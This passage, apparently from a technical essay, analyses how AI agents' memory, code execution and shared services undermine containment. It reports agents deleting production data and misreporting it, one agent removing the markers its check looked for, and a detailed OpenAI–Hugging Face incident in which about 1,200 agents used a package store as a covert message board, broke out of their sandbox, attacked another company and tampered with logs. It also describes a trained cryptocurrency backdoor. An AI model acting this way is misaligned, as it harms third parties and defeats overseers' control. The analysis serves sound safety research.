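The same study tested OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, with 20 programming tasks and up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes. In all seven combinations of model and platform, agents exposed planted passwords more often as the notes grew longer. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% (two tasks) on OpenClaw and 30% (six tasks) on SecLaw. No agent flagged the problem. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that long notes draw attention away from safety instructions and that routine talk of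 configurations makes handling passwords seem normal, and their results fit both explanations.

The risk can be partly detected before the model replies, because a harmful memory has to be retrieved first. A monitor that compared each question with the retrieved notes caught 97% of the violations in the simulated medical practice and 98% in the simulated university office. Its reported accuracy implies that roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. That might be acceptable if a warning only makes the system answer without memory, but less so if each warning interrupts a person.

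### Systems with no memory feature

An agent with no memory store can still receive text from its earlier calls. For example, a user might ask for some code on Monday and paste it into a new session on Friday to add a feature, so the agent's earlier output becomes part of its new input. Most of this influence is visible and useful, as when a comment in the code explains why a function exists.

Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Position*, studied a hidden form of memory, which they call implicit memory. A model marks its output in a way people are likely to overlook, then reads the mark when the output comes back as input. They distinguish induced implicit memory, which someone deliberately builds in through instructions or training, from organic implicit memory, which would arise by itself. They demonstrated the first kind and do not claim that today's models show the second.

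In one experiment, a model had to keep track of eight yes-or-no facts about a business's financial troubles. Given an input with some facts already marked, it had to carry them over and add any new ones. GPT-5.2 got all eight right 31.2% of the time without reasoning and 81.1% with a high level of reasoning. Six small models trained for the task did so 88.6% to 90.8% of the time. These figures measure a single hand-over. If each hand-over succeeded 90% of the time and errors were independent, eight in a row would all succeed about 43% of the time.

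The researchers had also trained the models to recommend a made-up cryptocurrency once all eight facts were present. The models did so in 90.1% to 98.4% of the cases where they should have, and in less than 2% of the others. A tester who sends only fresh, separate prompts might never see this behaviour, because it takes a series of sessions to trigger it.

These models store nothing between calls, so in a narrow sense they meet Lampson's requirement that a confined program be memoryless. But Salem and colleagues showed that a document can carry information past a reset without its reader noticing. For a system with no memory feature, the reset assumption therefore also requires that no call reads what an earlier call wrote. This is hard to guarantee once model output has spread to shared code, emails and web pages. Filters can remove some kinds of hidden marks, but Salem and colleagues expect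 no single filter to remove them all.

Models can reliably add information through this channel but can't reliably remove it, because a model can't tell whether the text in front of it is the latest version. If a mark is missing, an earlier call may have deleted it, or the text may date from before the mark was added.

Other writers use "implicit memory" differently. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean the working state inside a network during a computation. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) uses it to mean learned habits that affect behaviour without deliberate recall.

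### Reading, changing and deleting memories

Plain-text notes have a great advantage over weights because people can read them. Shapira and colleagues could check Mira's promise against its files, and they published a timeline of every change Ash made to its own files. An owner who finds a false statement in the notes can correct that one line. Nobody can do the same in a model's weights, which is why Drexler wanted any long-term memory to be in a form that people could audit. Memory may not stay this readable. Zhoubian and colleagues describe research designs, such as Titans, that adjust some of a model's parameters during use. Such a model would no longer be a fixed function, and its owner would have no notes to read.

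*Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) points out that deleting an agent's original record of a fact doesn't remove the copies the agent may have made in summaries, caches and embeddings (lists of numbers that a search tool uses to compare meanings). The paper proposes a score for how much information still leaks from each kind of storage after a deletion.

The agent Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them demanded that it delete everything about them. Ash removed the names from its memory files and reported that the record was gone, but its current context still contained the whole conversation. It also offered to show a list of its changes, which would display the deleted lines, so the names were still recoverable from the files' version history. An agent's statement that it has forgotten something is therefore poor evidence,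 and the owner has to check each place where a copy could be.

Even a complete and accurate set of notes may not explain what an agent does, because the notes are only part of the input and the model can fail to act on them, as Ash did when it refused about half of the constitution's orders. *ImplicitMemBench* found that adding a memory system gave uneven gains on tests of learned habits, where no model scored above 66%.

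Behaviour can also depend on information that no note contains. As a model reads text, it computes internal states for each token, and the software often caches them to avoid recomputing them. *MEMENTO* (2026) examines models that write short summaries of their earlier text and continue from those. In one experiment, a five-digit passcode was hidden in a passage whose summary was unrelated to it. A small network trained on the summary's cached states could recover the digits with 60% to 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. States from before the passage gave exactly 10%, so the information came from the passage.

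In such a system, the model receives more information than a person can see by reading the summary. Developers could close this channel by discarding the cached states and recomputing them from the summary alone. A new OpenClaw session already works from text alone, because it loads its notes from a text file. Within a session, however, the models in *MEMENTO* were less accurate without the original states, so developers have a reason to keep them.

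## Code execution: when the output is a program

A program that an agent saves to disk can run without any further call to the model, whereas a note in a memory file has no effect until a later call reads it. Agents that write software usually have a tool that runs the model's output as commands on a command line. The developer of an email tool decides in advance what the tool can do, but a command line runs whatever commands the model writes, limited only by the account's permissions and any sandbox around it.

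A short program can loop, start other programs, change files or schedule itself to run every night. In about a second, a single call to a model can produce three lines of code that record the time in a file once a minute. Once started, that program runs until someone stops it or the machine shuts down, even if the transcript is deleted and the model is switched off. Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle shuts down before anyone reads its answer, but that safeguard would achieve little if the answer were a program that was already running.

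### One line, different effects

The command `cp draft.txt report.txt` copies a file to a new name. What it does to the user's work depends on the folder.

| What the folder contains | What the command does |
|---|---|
| No file called `report.txt` | Makes a second copy of the draft, and nothing is lost |
| A finished `report.txt` | Replaces the finished report with the draft |
| A `report.txt` that is a link to a colleague's file | Replaces the colleague's file, in another folder |

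In the notation of the agent loop, the environment's next state comes from $E(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. All three rows have the same action $a_t$ but different states $s_t$, so predicting the result requires knowing the state as well as the command.

The usual fix for the inert-output assumption is to have a person read the output before it takes effect. This works less well for programs than for an oracle's answers, because to predict what a program will do, the reader also has to know the machine it will run on. Even that isn't always enough, since Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But most commands that agents run are simple, and surprises more often come from the state of the machine.

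Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes a November 2025 case in which Claude Code created a folder named `~` by mistake and later tried to delete it. The command line treats an unquoted `~` as shorthand for the user's home folder, so it substituted that folder's address before running the delete command. With quotation marks around the `~`, the command would have removed only the stray folder.

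Testers can't simply replay an agent's session if its commands changed the machine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a workaround in which a second model imitates the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a database of real responses. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the replayed one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

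### The AI Scientist's time limit

*The AI Scientist* (2024), an early example from the company Sakana AI and two universities, introduced a system that proposes machine learning ideas, writes and runs experiments, and turns the results into papers. The researchers let it edit and run the experiment code within a time limit.

In one run, the code launched itself again, and the number of processes grew out of control until a person intervened. In another, the code saved a copy of the network being trained after every update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments ran over the time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective, shows one such edit, which raised the limit from two hours to four.

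People could undo all of this by stopping the processes, deleting the files and restoring the old number. Programmers routinely extend a time limit when a test runs too long, so the edit is not good evidence that the system wanted to escape supervision. The researchers had put the limit in code that the system could edit, where it had little more force than a written request. An operating system can enforce a two-hour limit from outside the program, so that editing the program doesn't change the limit.

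The same freedom sometimes helped. In one set of experiments, the researchers had forgotten to create a folder for the results, and the model found and fixed the mistake in every run that produced a paper.

### Databases and home folders

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, but the agent deleted his production database, which held the application's live records. The freeze was an instruction to the agent and did not remove its access to delete the database.

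The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved version, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway, and in a post reproduced by LatestLY he wrote that the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already said a rollback would reverse database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases and a planning-only mode for the agent. Both measures limit what the agent can reach, so they don't depend on the model following a freeze.

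A similar deletion in April 2026 did more lasting damage. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using Cursor, a programming agent, with Claude Opus 4.6. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. It sent one request to the company's cloud provider, Railway, that deleted the production database and its backups within nine seconds.

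Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of data. The loss may not have been permanent. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data and that a full reconstruction was expected to take weeks, but it is a weaker source and gets the date of the deletion wrong.

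In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, posting as lifeof_jer, blames failures at two vendors as well as the agent. The "confession" lists the safety rules the agent had broken. It is weak evidence of why the agent broke them, because the model wrote it afterwards, when asked for an explanation. The Replit agent's statement about the rollback came from the same kind of process and was false.

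In July 2026 users of OpenAI's Codex began to report that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) lists several cases, including a chief executive who lost nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up task and a developer who lost a production database to tests he hadn't asked for. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said that most often the users had turned on full access and were running Codex without a sandbox or automatic review (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model tried to use `$HOME`, a variable that normally holds the location of the user's home folder, for a temporary folder, and then deleted the home folder by mistake.

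The same delete command can be harmless in one session and destructive in another. Suppose one command points `$HOME` at a temporary folder and a later command deletes whatever `$HOME` points to. If both run in the same session, the second deletes some scratch files, but if it runs in a fresh session, where `$HOME` has its usual value, it deletes the user's documents.

Before release, OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol for destructive actions by planting a user's changes among the files and checking whether the model overwrote them while doing another task. The model matched GPT-5.5 on the combined measure of finishing the task and leaving those changes alone. The test exercised a whole agent at work, but it checked for a different mistake from the one users encountered the following week. OpenAI did warn that the new model went beyond users' intentions more often than its predecessor, and advised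 people to supervise long coding sessions.

One of its examples came from inside the company. A user had authorized the agent to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware. The agent couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it substituted three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost.

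### What makes a deletion permanent

The text of a command and the agent's own report aren't enough to establish whether people can undo it. A deletion is reversible if a copy survives somewhere the deletion didn't reach. Lemkin's earlier version survived. PocketOS had backups that protected it against a disk failure, but the agent's request to delete the database deleted them too.

Another accident, reported that September, shows the same weakness on a single computer. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was repairing software for analysing stock options. The testing environment it had to rebuild contained junctions, a Windows feature that makes a folder stored elsewhere appear inside another. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them to the live files and deleted about 48,000. It also damaged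 the project's Git repository, and the record of earlier versions, which programmers use to undo mistakes, could not be recovered. Other developers criticized the lack of a remote backup.

That deletion took less than two minutes, at a rate of at least 400 files a second, so nobody watching the screen could have judged each one in time. At PocketOS the whole event lasted nine seconds. Supervision has to happen before such a command runs, or there has to be a copy of the data to restore from.

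Restoring files from a backup returns part of $s_t$ to an earlier value, but it doesn't undo what has happened outside those files. Even with a nightly backup, a business can lose almost a full day's work, and restoring the files won't bring back customers who couldn't book a rental car during a 30-hour outage.

### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

The files an agent can edit may include its own scaffold. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced proof with testing. Its system began with one simple programming agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a command line and a file-editing tool, and ran for 80 rounds.

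1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores raise an agent's chance of selection and many existing offspring lower it, but every agent has some chance.
2. The model reads the logs of the parent's test results and proposes one new feature. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and carries it out on a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
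4. Any new agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The last rule matters because a change that lowers an agent's score can still lead to a better agent later. The best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored below their parents. A comparison system that always built on its latest version did worse. Another, in which the original agent made all the changes, also did worse, and its gains soon levelled off.

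On SWE-bench, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best of its descendants solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the first agent solved 14.2% and the best one 30.7%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the best agent had done better, solving 38.0%. An agent chosen for its score on a small set of tasks will usually do worse on the rest, so the SWE-bench figure, which also comes from a subset, may be somewhat inflated too.

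The changes were unremarkable. The agent could now replace one passage instead of a whole file, and it learned to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. The changes helped more than one model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% with the final scaffold, compared with 19.0% with the original. The original scaffold was deliberately bare, however, so an agent that started with a good one would have less to gain.

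Nobody changed the model's weights at any point. In the earlier notation, where $S(M, H, B)$ is the score of model $M$ in scaffold $H$ with budget $B$, the search changed only $H$:

$$S(M, H_0, B) = 20\% \quad\longrightarrow\quad S(M, H_{\text{best}}, B') = 50\%$$

The budget per task may also have changed, because several attempts need a larger budget than one. Suppose a company had decided that any agent solving more than 40% of these tasks needed extra safeguards. It would have cleared the first version, and the system would then have exceeded 40% without a new model or release. The test of $H_0$ was accurate, but $H_0$ was no longer in use. This is another way the test-transfer assumption can fail, and it affects tests of whole agents as well as tests of single replies.

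Zhang and colleagues limited this problem by testing every version, keeping a record of each change, and not letting the agents alter the procedure that selected and stored them. Later systems have relaxed some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools during a task, leaving no chance to test a change separately before the agent uses it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can itself be changed.

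Testing each version also works only if the test measures the right thing. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce a fault in which the model writes out an imaginary tool call and its imaginary result. The scaffold put special markers in the log whenever a real tool ran. An agent lost points if those markers appeared in the model's own text, because that meant the model was imitating a tool call. One agent got a perfect score after only two changes by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The check then found no markers, but the fault remained. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they saw this kind of cheating more often when they didn't hide it. Another agent reduced the fault honestly and scored 1.67 out of 2, so a search based only on scores would have chosen the agent that cheated.

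### What a sandbox promises

A sandbox restricts what code can access. If code is allowed to write only in one folder, the operating system blocks writes anywhere else, regardless of what the model has read or produced. This makes a sandbox much stronger than Lemkin's freeze or the written rules at PocketOS, which worked only if the model followed them.

Different accidents require different limits. A sandbox that restricted writing to the project folder would have stopped the deletion of home folders. Caps on storage and the number of processes would have contained the AI Scientist. Neither would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which happened on the provider's machines after an authorized request. Preventing it would have required blocking network access or using a login that couldn't delete anything. In the September accident, a sandbox would have helped only if the live files were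 outside the permitted area and the sandbox checked where a junction led.

Vaughan writes that none of the reported GPT-5.6 deletions happened while Codex's sandbox or approval settings were in place. Sottiaux made the weaker claim that full access was the most common condition. We can't calculate a failure rate from public reports, but how permissions work is a better argument here than the number of reports, because a program can't delete a folder it has no permission to change.

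A sandbox's guarantee doesn't cover damage inside it. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access, and the agent that removed the markers never left its sandbox. It damaged the researchers' measurement, which no file or network rule protected. A sandbox also can't protect an agent's working files from mistakes, because the agent has to be able to change them.

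A sandbox confines a program only while the program runs inside it. People use programming agents to get code they can run elsewhere, and a program that was confined in testing has whatever permissions its new machine gives it. Someone who copies a program out of a sandbox and runs it is in the same position as a person who acts on an oracle's answer, but may also be unable to tell what the program will do by reading it.

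A sandbox is usually less restrictive than the box that older writers on boxing had in mind. Their box had one narrow channel, while a working sandbox may allow package downloads, a shared project folder and several logins. Its builders seldom attempt the full search for leaks that Lampson asked for. Calling a system sandboxed guarantees very little about how it is contained. *The AI Scientist* described its own set-up as minimally sandboxed and recommended isolated containers, restricted internet access and storage limits, yet *AI Finds A Way* describes the same system as running in a controlled sandbox. Anyone relying on a sandbox therefore needs a list of what it blocks and some evidence that the blocks work. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity evaluations in a sandbox that was supposed to be separate from both its internal systems and the public internet, and in July 2026 the models being tested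 reached both.

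## Network access and shared services: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had left one service open to the agents in that sandbox so that they could install software, and the agents got out through it. A graph shows how one permitted connection can undo the isolation. Each agent, service and outside system is a dot, and an arrow runs from $u$ to $v$ if something $u$ does can change what $v$ later reads. We write $u \rightsquigarrow v$ if a chain of arrows leads from $u$ to $v$. Two agents $A$ and $B$ are isolated only if neither $A \rightsquigarrow B$ nor $B \rightsquigarrow A$ holds. A firewall that blocks traffic between them removes the direct arrow $A \to B$ but leaves every longer route in place.

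### Two agents and a package store

Suppose $A$ and $B$ work on unrelated tasks in separate sandboxes, with no internet access and no connection to each other. Both can use a package store $S$, a server that holds ready-made software for other programs to download. When someone asks for a package that $S$ doesn't have, it fetches the package from a public registry $P$ and keeps a copy. The arrows are

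$$A \leftrightarrow S \leftrightarrow B, \qquad S \leftrightarrow P$$

Agent $A$ needs a table of exchange rates that is missing from its task. It uploads an empty file named `need-exchange-rates` to the package store $S$. Later, $B$ lists the contents of $S$ while looking for a package, sees the filename, and uploads the table from its own files. $A$ then downloads it. The agents have exchanged a request and a reply through $S$, although the traffic logs show only permitted connections to the package store.

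Removing upload permission may not be enough. If $S$ shows users which packages others have requested, $A$ can request a package called `need-exchange-rates`, and the name will appear in the list even though no such package exists. In a similar example from Lampson's 1973 paper, a program sends signals through a file it has permission only to read. The arrow $A \to S$ exists if anything $A$ does leaves a trace that others can find, whatever the permission is called.

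$A$'s route to the internet runs through $S$. As long as $S$ contacts only the registry, and only to fetch packages, $A$ can do little with this route. But if a flaw in $S$ lets a user choose which address it contacts, the arrow $S \to P$ becomes an arrow to every public website, even though $A$'s own sandbox hasn't changed. The isolation of a sandbox with one permitted service can therefore be broken by flaws in that service, including ones nobody has found yet.

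With $n$ agents, the store adds $2n$ arrows and connects $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of agents. For 1,200 agents, that is 2,400 arrows and 1,438,800 pairs. An engineer who checks the agents one at a time will find a single permitted connection for each. The store also keeps its files, so one agent can pass information to another that starts a week after the first has stopped.

### Notes left in May

OpenAI gave each training or test run its own isolated container. Many runs could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI hosted internally. These runs logged in to the store with the same account. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent first wrote a file of its own to the store on 20 April 2026.

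On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make the package store fetch the documents, but failed and left a file in the store. Four days later, another agent, which was missing a protein database file, left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents had begun to find notes like this one and add their own.

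According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this kind of communication usually began as external memory. An agent would save a note outside its context, and another agent would find it and infer that it could use the same place to communicate. Because any agent that reads a note can treat it as a message, a developer who lets agents keep notes in a shared place also gives them a way to communicate, even if unintentionally.

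By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the store, partly by using information from the notes. At about that time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the store and made it unavailable. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. It also blocked the flaw the agents had used to gain control and stopped giving new runs the shared login. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages through the rebuilt store.

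| Date in 2026 | What agents could newly reach | Did it take a software flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Other training runs, through notes in the store | No |
| 26 May | The public internet, through the store | Yes |
| 26 June | Administrator control of the store | Yes |
| 8 July | Other test runs, through the rebuilt store | No |
| 8 July | The public internet again | Yes |
| 11 July | Hugging Face's production systems | Yes, and login details that users had exposed |
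| 19 July | Administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Yes |

The agents could communicate without exploiting a flaw, because the permissions they needed to install packages also let them create folders whose names other agents could read. Fixing the flaws could delay the agents' access to the internet, but it left this route, $A \to S \to B$, open. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response in early July didn't know about the message board or understand why the communication mattered.

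### The July attack

The tests that resumed on 7 July used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later investigated their behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR estimated that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

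Late on 8 July, an agent concluded that the weakness it had to use could not produce its flag. It created a folder in the store and used a request for help as the folder's name. Other agents found the folder and copied the method, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Some of these agents organized the others. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and the newer agent then handed out hundreds of assignments. METR's investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the newer agent. A project could therefore continue after the agent that began it had stopped.

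Agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but could produce information for other agents. In one group of experiments, agents near the end of their budgets left behind programs to report on the scoring process after the agents had shut down. An agent working alone could not have benefited from this, because it would no longer be running when the report arrived.

Within hours of the board's creation, its users had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended weakness. Most of their joint work went into getting around this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

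The agents' search for information about the scorer led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July an agent found working login details that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and it posted them on the board. The next day agents broke into the company's production systems, and most of the agents then active on the board joined in. About 700 took part in all. They ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

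Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether the intruders had affected its data. On 20 July, after a separate alert about its internal systems, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

### Unsolved tasks and pooled discoveries

No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

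$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer they worked on a task. This fits Pan and colleagues' experiments on agents that keep trying after a failure. But the comparison doesn't separate impossible tasks from very hard ones. METR estimates that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended, which is more than the 22% that nobody had solved. Both figures could be right, because a scorer that checks only the flag would count an impossible task as solved if a model had cheated.

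The board made the agents more capable by letting them combine discoveries. Suppose a route out of a sandbox requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each of them. One agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one finds the whole route is about 0.12%. If they share their discoveries, they need only one agent to make each discovery, and the chance is

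$$\left(1 - 0.99^{1200}\right)^3 \approx 99.998\%$$

The calculation assumes that agents can make the discoveries in any order and that every agent can use what the others find. In the incident, many steps depended on earlier ones, and the agents sometimes duplicated or damaged each other's work. METR's investigators still judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. A security test that runs each agent alone would miss what a group can do together, however many times testers repeat it.

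Removing the main board wouldn't have stopped the agents from communicating. They had set up another board in a different part of the store about five hours earlier. METR found that they also passed information through Hugging Face datasets, an outside file-sharing service and other features of the store. Most messages went through the main board, but the agents also had routes that nobody at OpenAI had listed.

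One of those routes let later runs benefit from the work of earlier ones, even though each run had its own container and began with an empty context. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store, and used it to regain administrator access without repeating the original break-in.

### Training while the channel was open

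The research model that drove the attack had itself gone through reinforcement learning while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. So the independence assumption had failed during training, before the July tests began. Developers normally set up training episodes as separate attempts. If $x_i$ is the task in episode $i$ and $\tau_i$ is everything that happens in it, then

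$$\tau_i \sim p_\theta(\tau \mid x_i)$$

With a shared store that holds contents $M_i$ when the episode starts, this becomes

$$\tau_i \sim p_\theta(\tau \mid x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = M_i \cup W(\tau_i)$$

where $W(\tau_i)$ is whatever the episode leaves in the store. (Real episodes also overlap, so one can affect another while both are running.) The reward for one attempt can now depend on what an agent did in another. If an agent finds an answer in the store and submits it, training strengthens whatever led it to look there. Asking for help can pay in the same way, provided that the reply arrives before the episode ends.

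It is harder to explain why an agent would answer another agent's question, because doing so earns no reward in its own episode. OpenAI believes the model picked up the habit in other training tasks, where several agents work together through an official tool and helping another agent can improve the result. The model then carried the habit over, OpenAI believes, to tasks where it was supposed to work alone. This would fit METR's observation in July that agents regularly shared information that didn't help with their own tasks.

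OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs using a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly the same throughout the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also increased. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it and received a high reward.

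The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives the same explanation in an essay quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). A scoring program that fails to detect cheating rewards it, which makes similar cheating more likely. This plausibly explains how the behaviour grew, but we can't tell from the rising rates how much the open channel contributed, because the model was also learning from flawed tasks and from official teamwork. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train a similar model with the channel closed.

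Cohen and colleagues' sealed-room design depended on a boundary around each episode's rewards. OpenAI's containers separated each agent's files but left a shared store that the agents could all reach. The store also affects how to read a benchmark score. In the notation $S(M, H, B)$ used earlier, an agent with access to the store has more than its own budget $B$, because it can use work done by hundreds of others. If ten agents submit an answer that one of them found, a tester who counts ten independent successes will overestimate the model's ability.

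### Misaligned agents or a badly built sandbox?

The agents' written reasoning is the best evidence for calling this an alignment failure. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same thing but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that more than 90% joined in. In all its transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none of them told anyone.

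Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal capacity that the incident was far more severe than she had expected (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). She felt that it was more than halfway from the known cases of cheating six months earlier to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. She argues that another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate future agents to keep a hidden group running inside the company. She expects rapid progress to make them capable of this within about six months, and they could then recruit later models. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and she notes that they made little effort to hide from people.

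Security engineers explain the incident more simply, as a familiar failure of isolation. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) writes that OpenAI put supposedly separate programs behind a boundary, then gave them a shared, writable service connected to the internet. Programs can use such a service as a message board, whether or not anyone intended it. He adds that OpenAI had trained a model to be persistent and to find security flaws, so it should have assumed the model would break out.

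Horatau is right about the message board, and his explanation covers most of what went wrong with the independence assumption. It also explains why the agents had any connection at all, which readers of Cotra's post had asked. The agents needed software packages for their work, and OpenAI treated the package store as a safe way to supply them. But the shared store doesn't fully explain why the agents attacked another company, which also depends on what they did with the connection. Most programs that install packages never leave notes for one another, even when an engineer has configured the store badly.

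OpenAI points to the reduced safeguards in its tests. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work to measure the model's full ability, and the agents ran without the instructions and action reviews that its products use. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the production scaffold and instructions cut the tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. OpenAI also says its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

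These results make it much less likely that an ordinary customer's agent would have done the same, but we can't infer from them how a large group would behave with the safeguards on. The agents recruited one another, so a hundredfold reduction wouldn't necessarily leave about seven attackers out of 700, as it would if each had decided independently. The effect could be larger or smaller. With fewer agents deciding to attack on their own, the attack might never have started, or one success posted on the board might still have drawn in the rest. OpenAI also designed the new test and tuned its monitor after learning what to look for.

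The spill-over from multi-agent training may explain why one agent adopted another's plan. OpenAI's agents had learned to cooperate without learning to check who was making a request. In an exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the test target. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and went ahead, although nobody with authority over the task had given it. This is close to a prompt injection, except that the agent that wrote the message wasn't trying to attack the one that read it.

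Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left. When one agent proposed using a system the agents had broken into to email the owner of a restricted dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. Agents could spread restraint through the board as well as bad instructions, but METR found that ethical objections only rarely limited what agents did.

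The evidence supports all four explanations, and they are compatible. The shared store let the agents communicate, training made them likely to use it and to keep going when a task couldn't be done, and the missing safeguards left little to stop them. OpenAI could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face by fixing the isolation alone, provided it closed every route, but the model would still have been disposed to attack another company to pass a test.

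### What the outside investigators could check

METR and Redwood had unusually good access, but they could not test all of these explanations. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Their investigation did not cover the earlier training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself or the company's response. The explanation based on multi-agent training therefore rests almost entirely on OpenAI's own analysis.

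Three investigators spent six days on site over three visits. They couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

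The first 285 or so transcripts the investigators received covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and a report based on them alone would have missed much of how the agents organized themselves. By the last visit, the investigators had about 1,300, which they estimate covered just over 90% of the activity on the board. Some agents had also tampered with parts of their own logs.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, such as omitting a large amount of data from an early chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR saw no sign that it had lied but couldn't rule this out. The message counts are more reliable than the findings about motives. For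 example, the analysis tagged 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour as wanting information about the scorer, but the investigators didn't have time to check those tags in detail.

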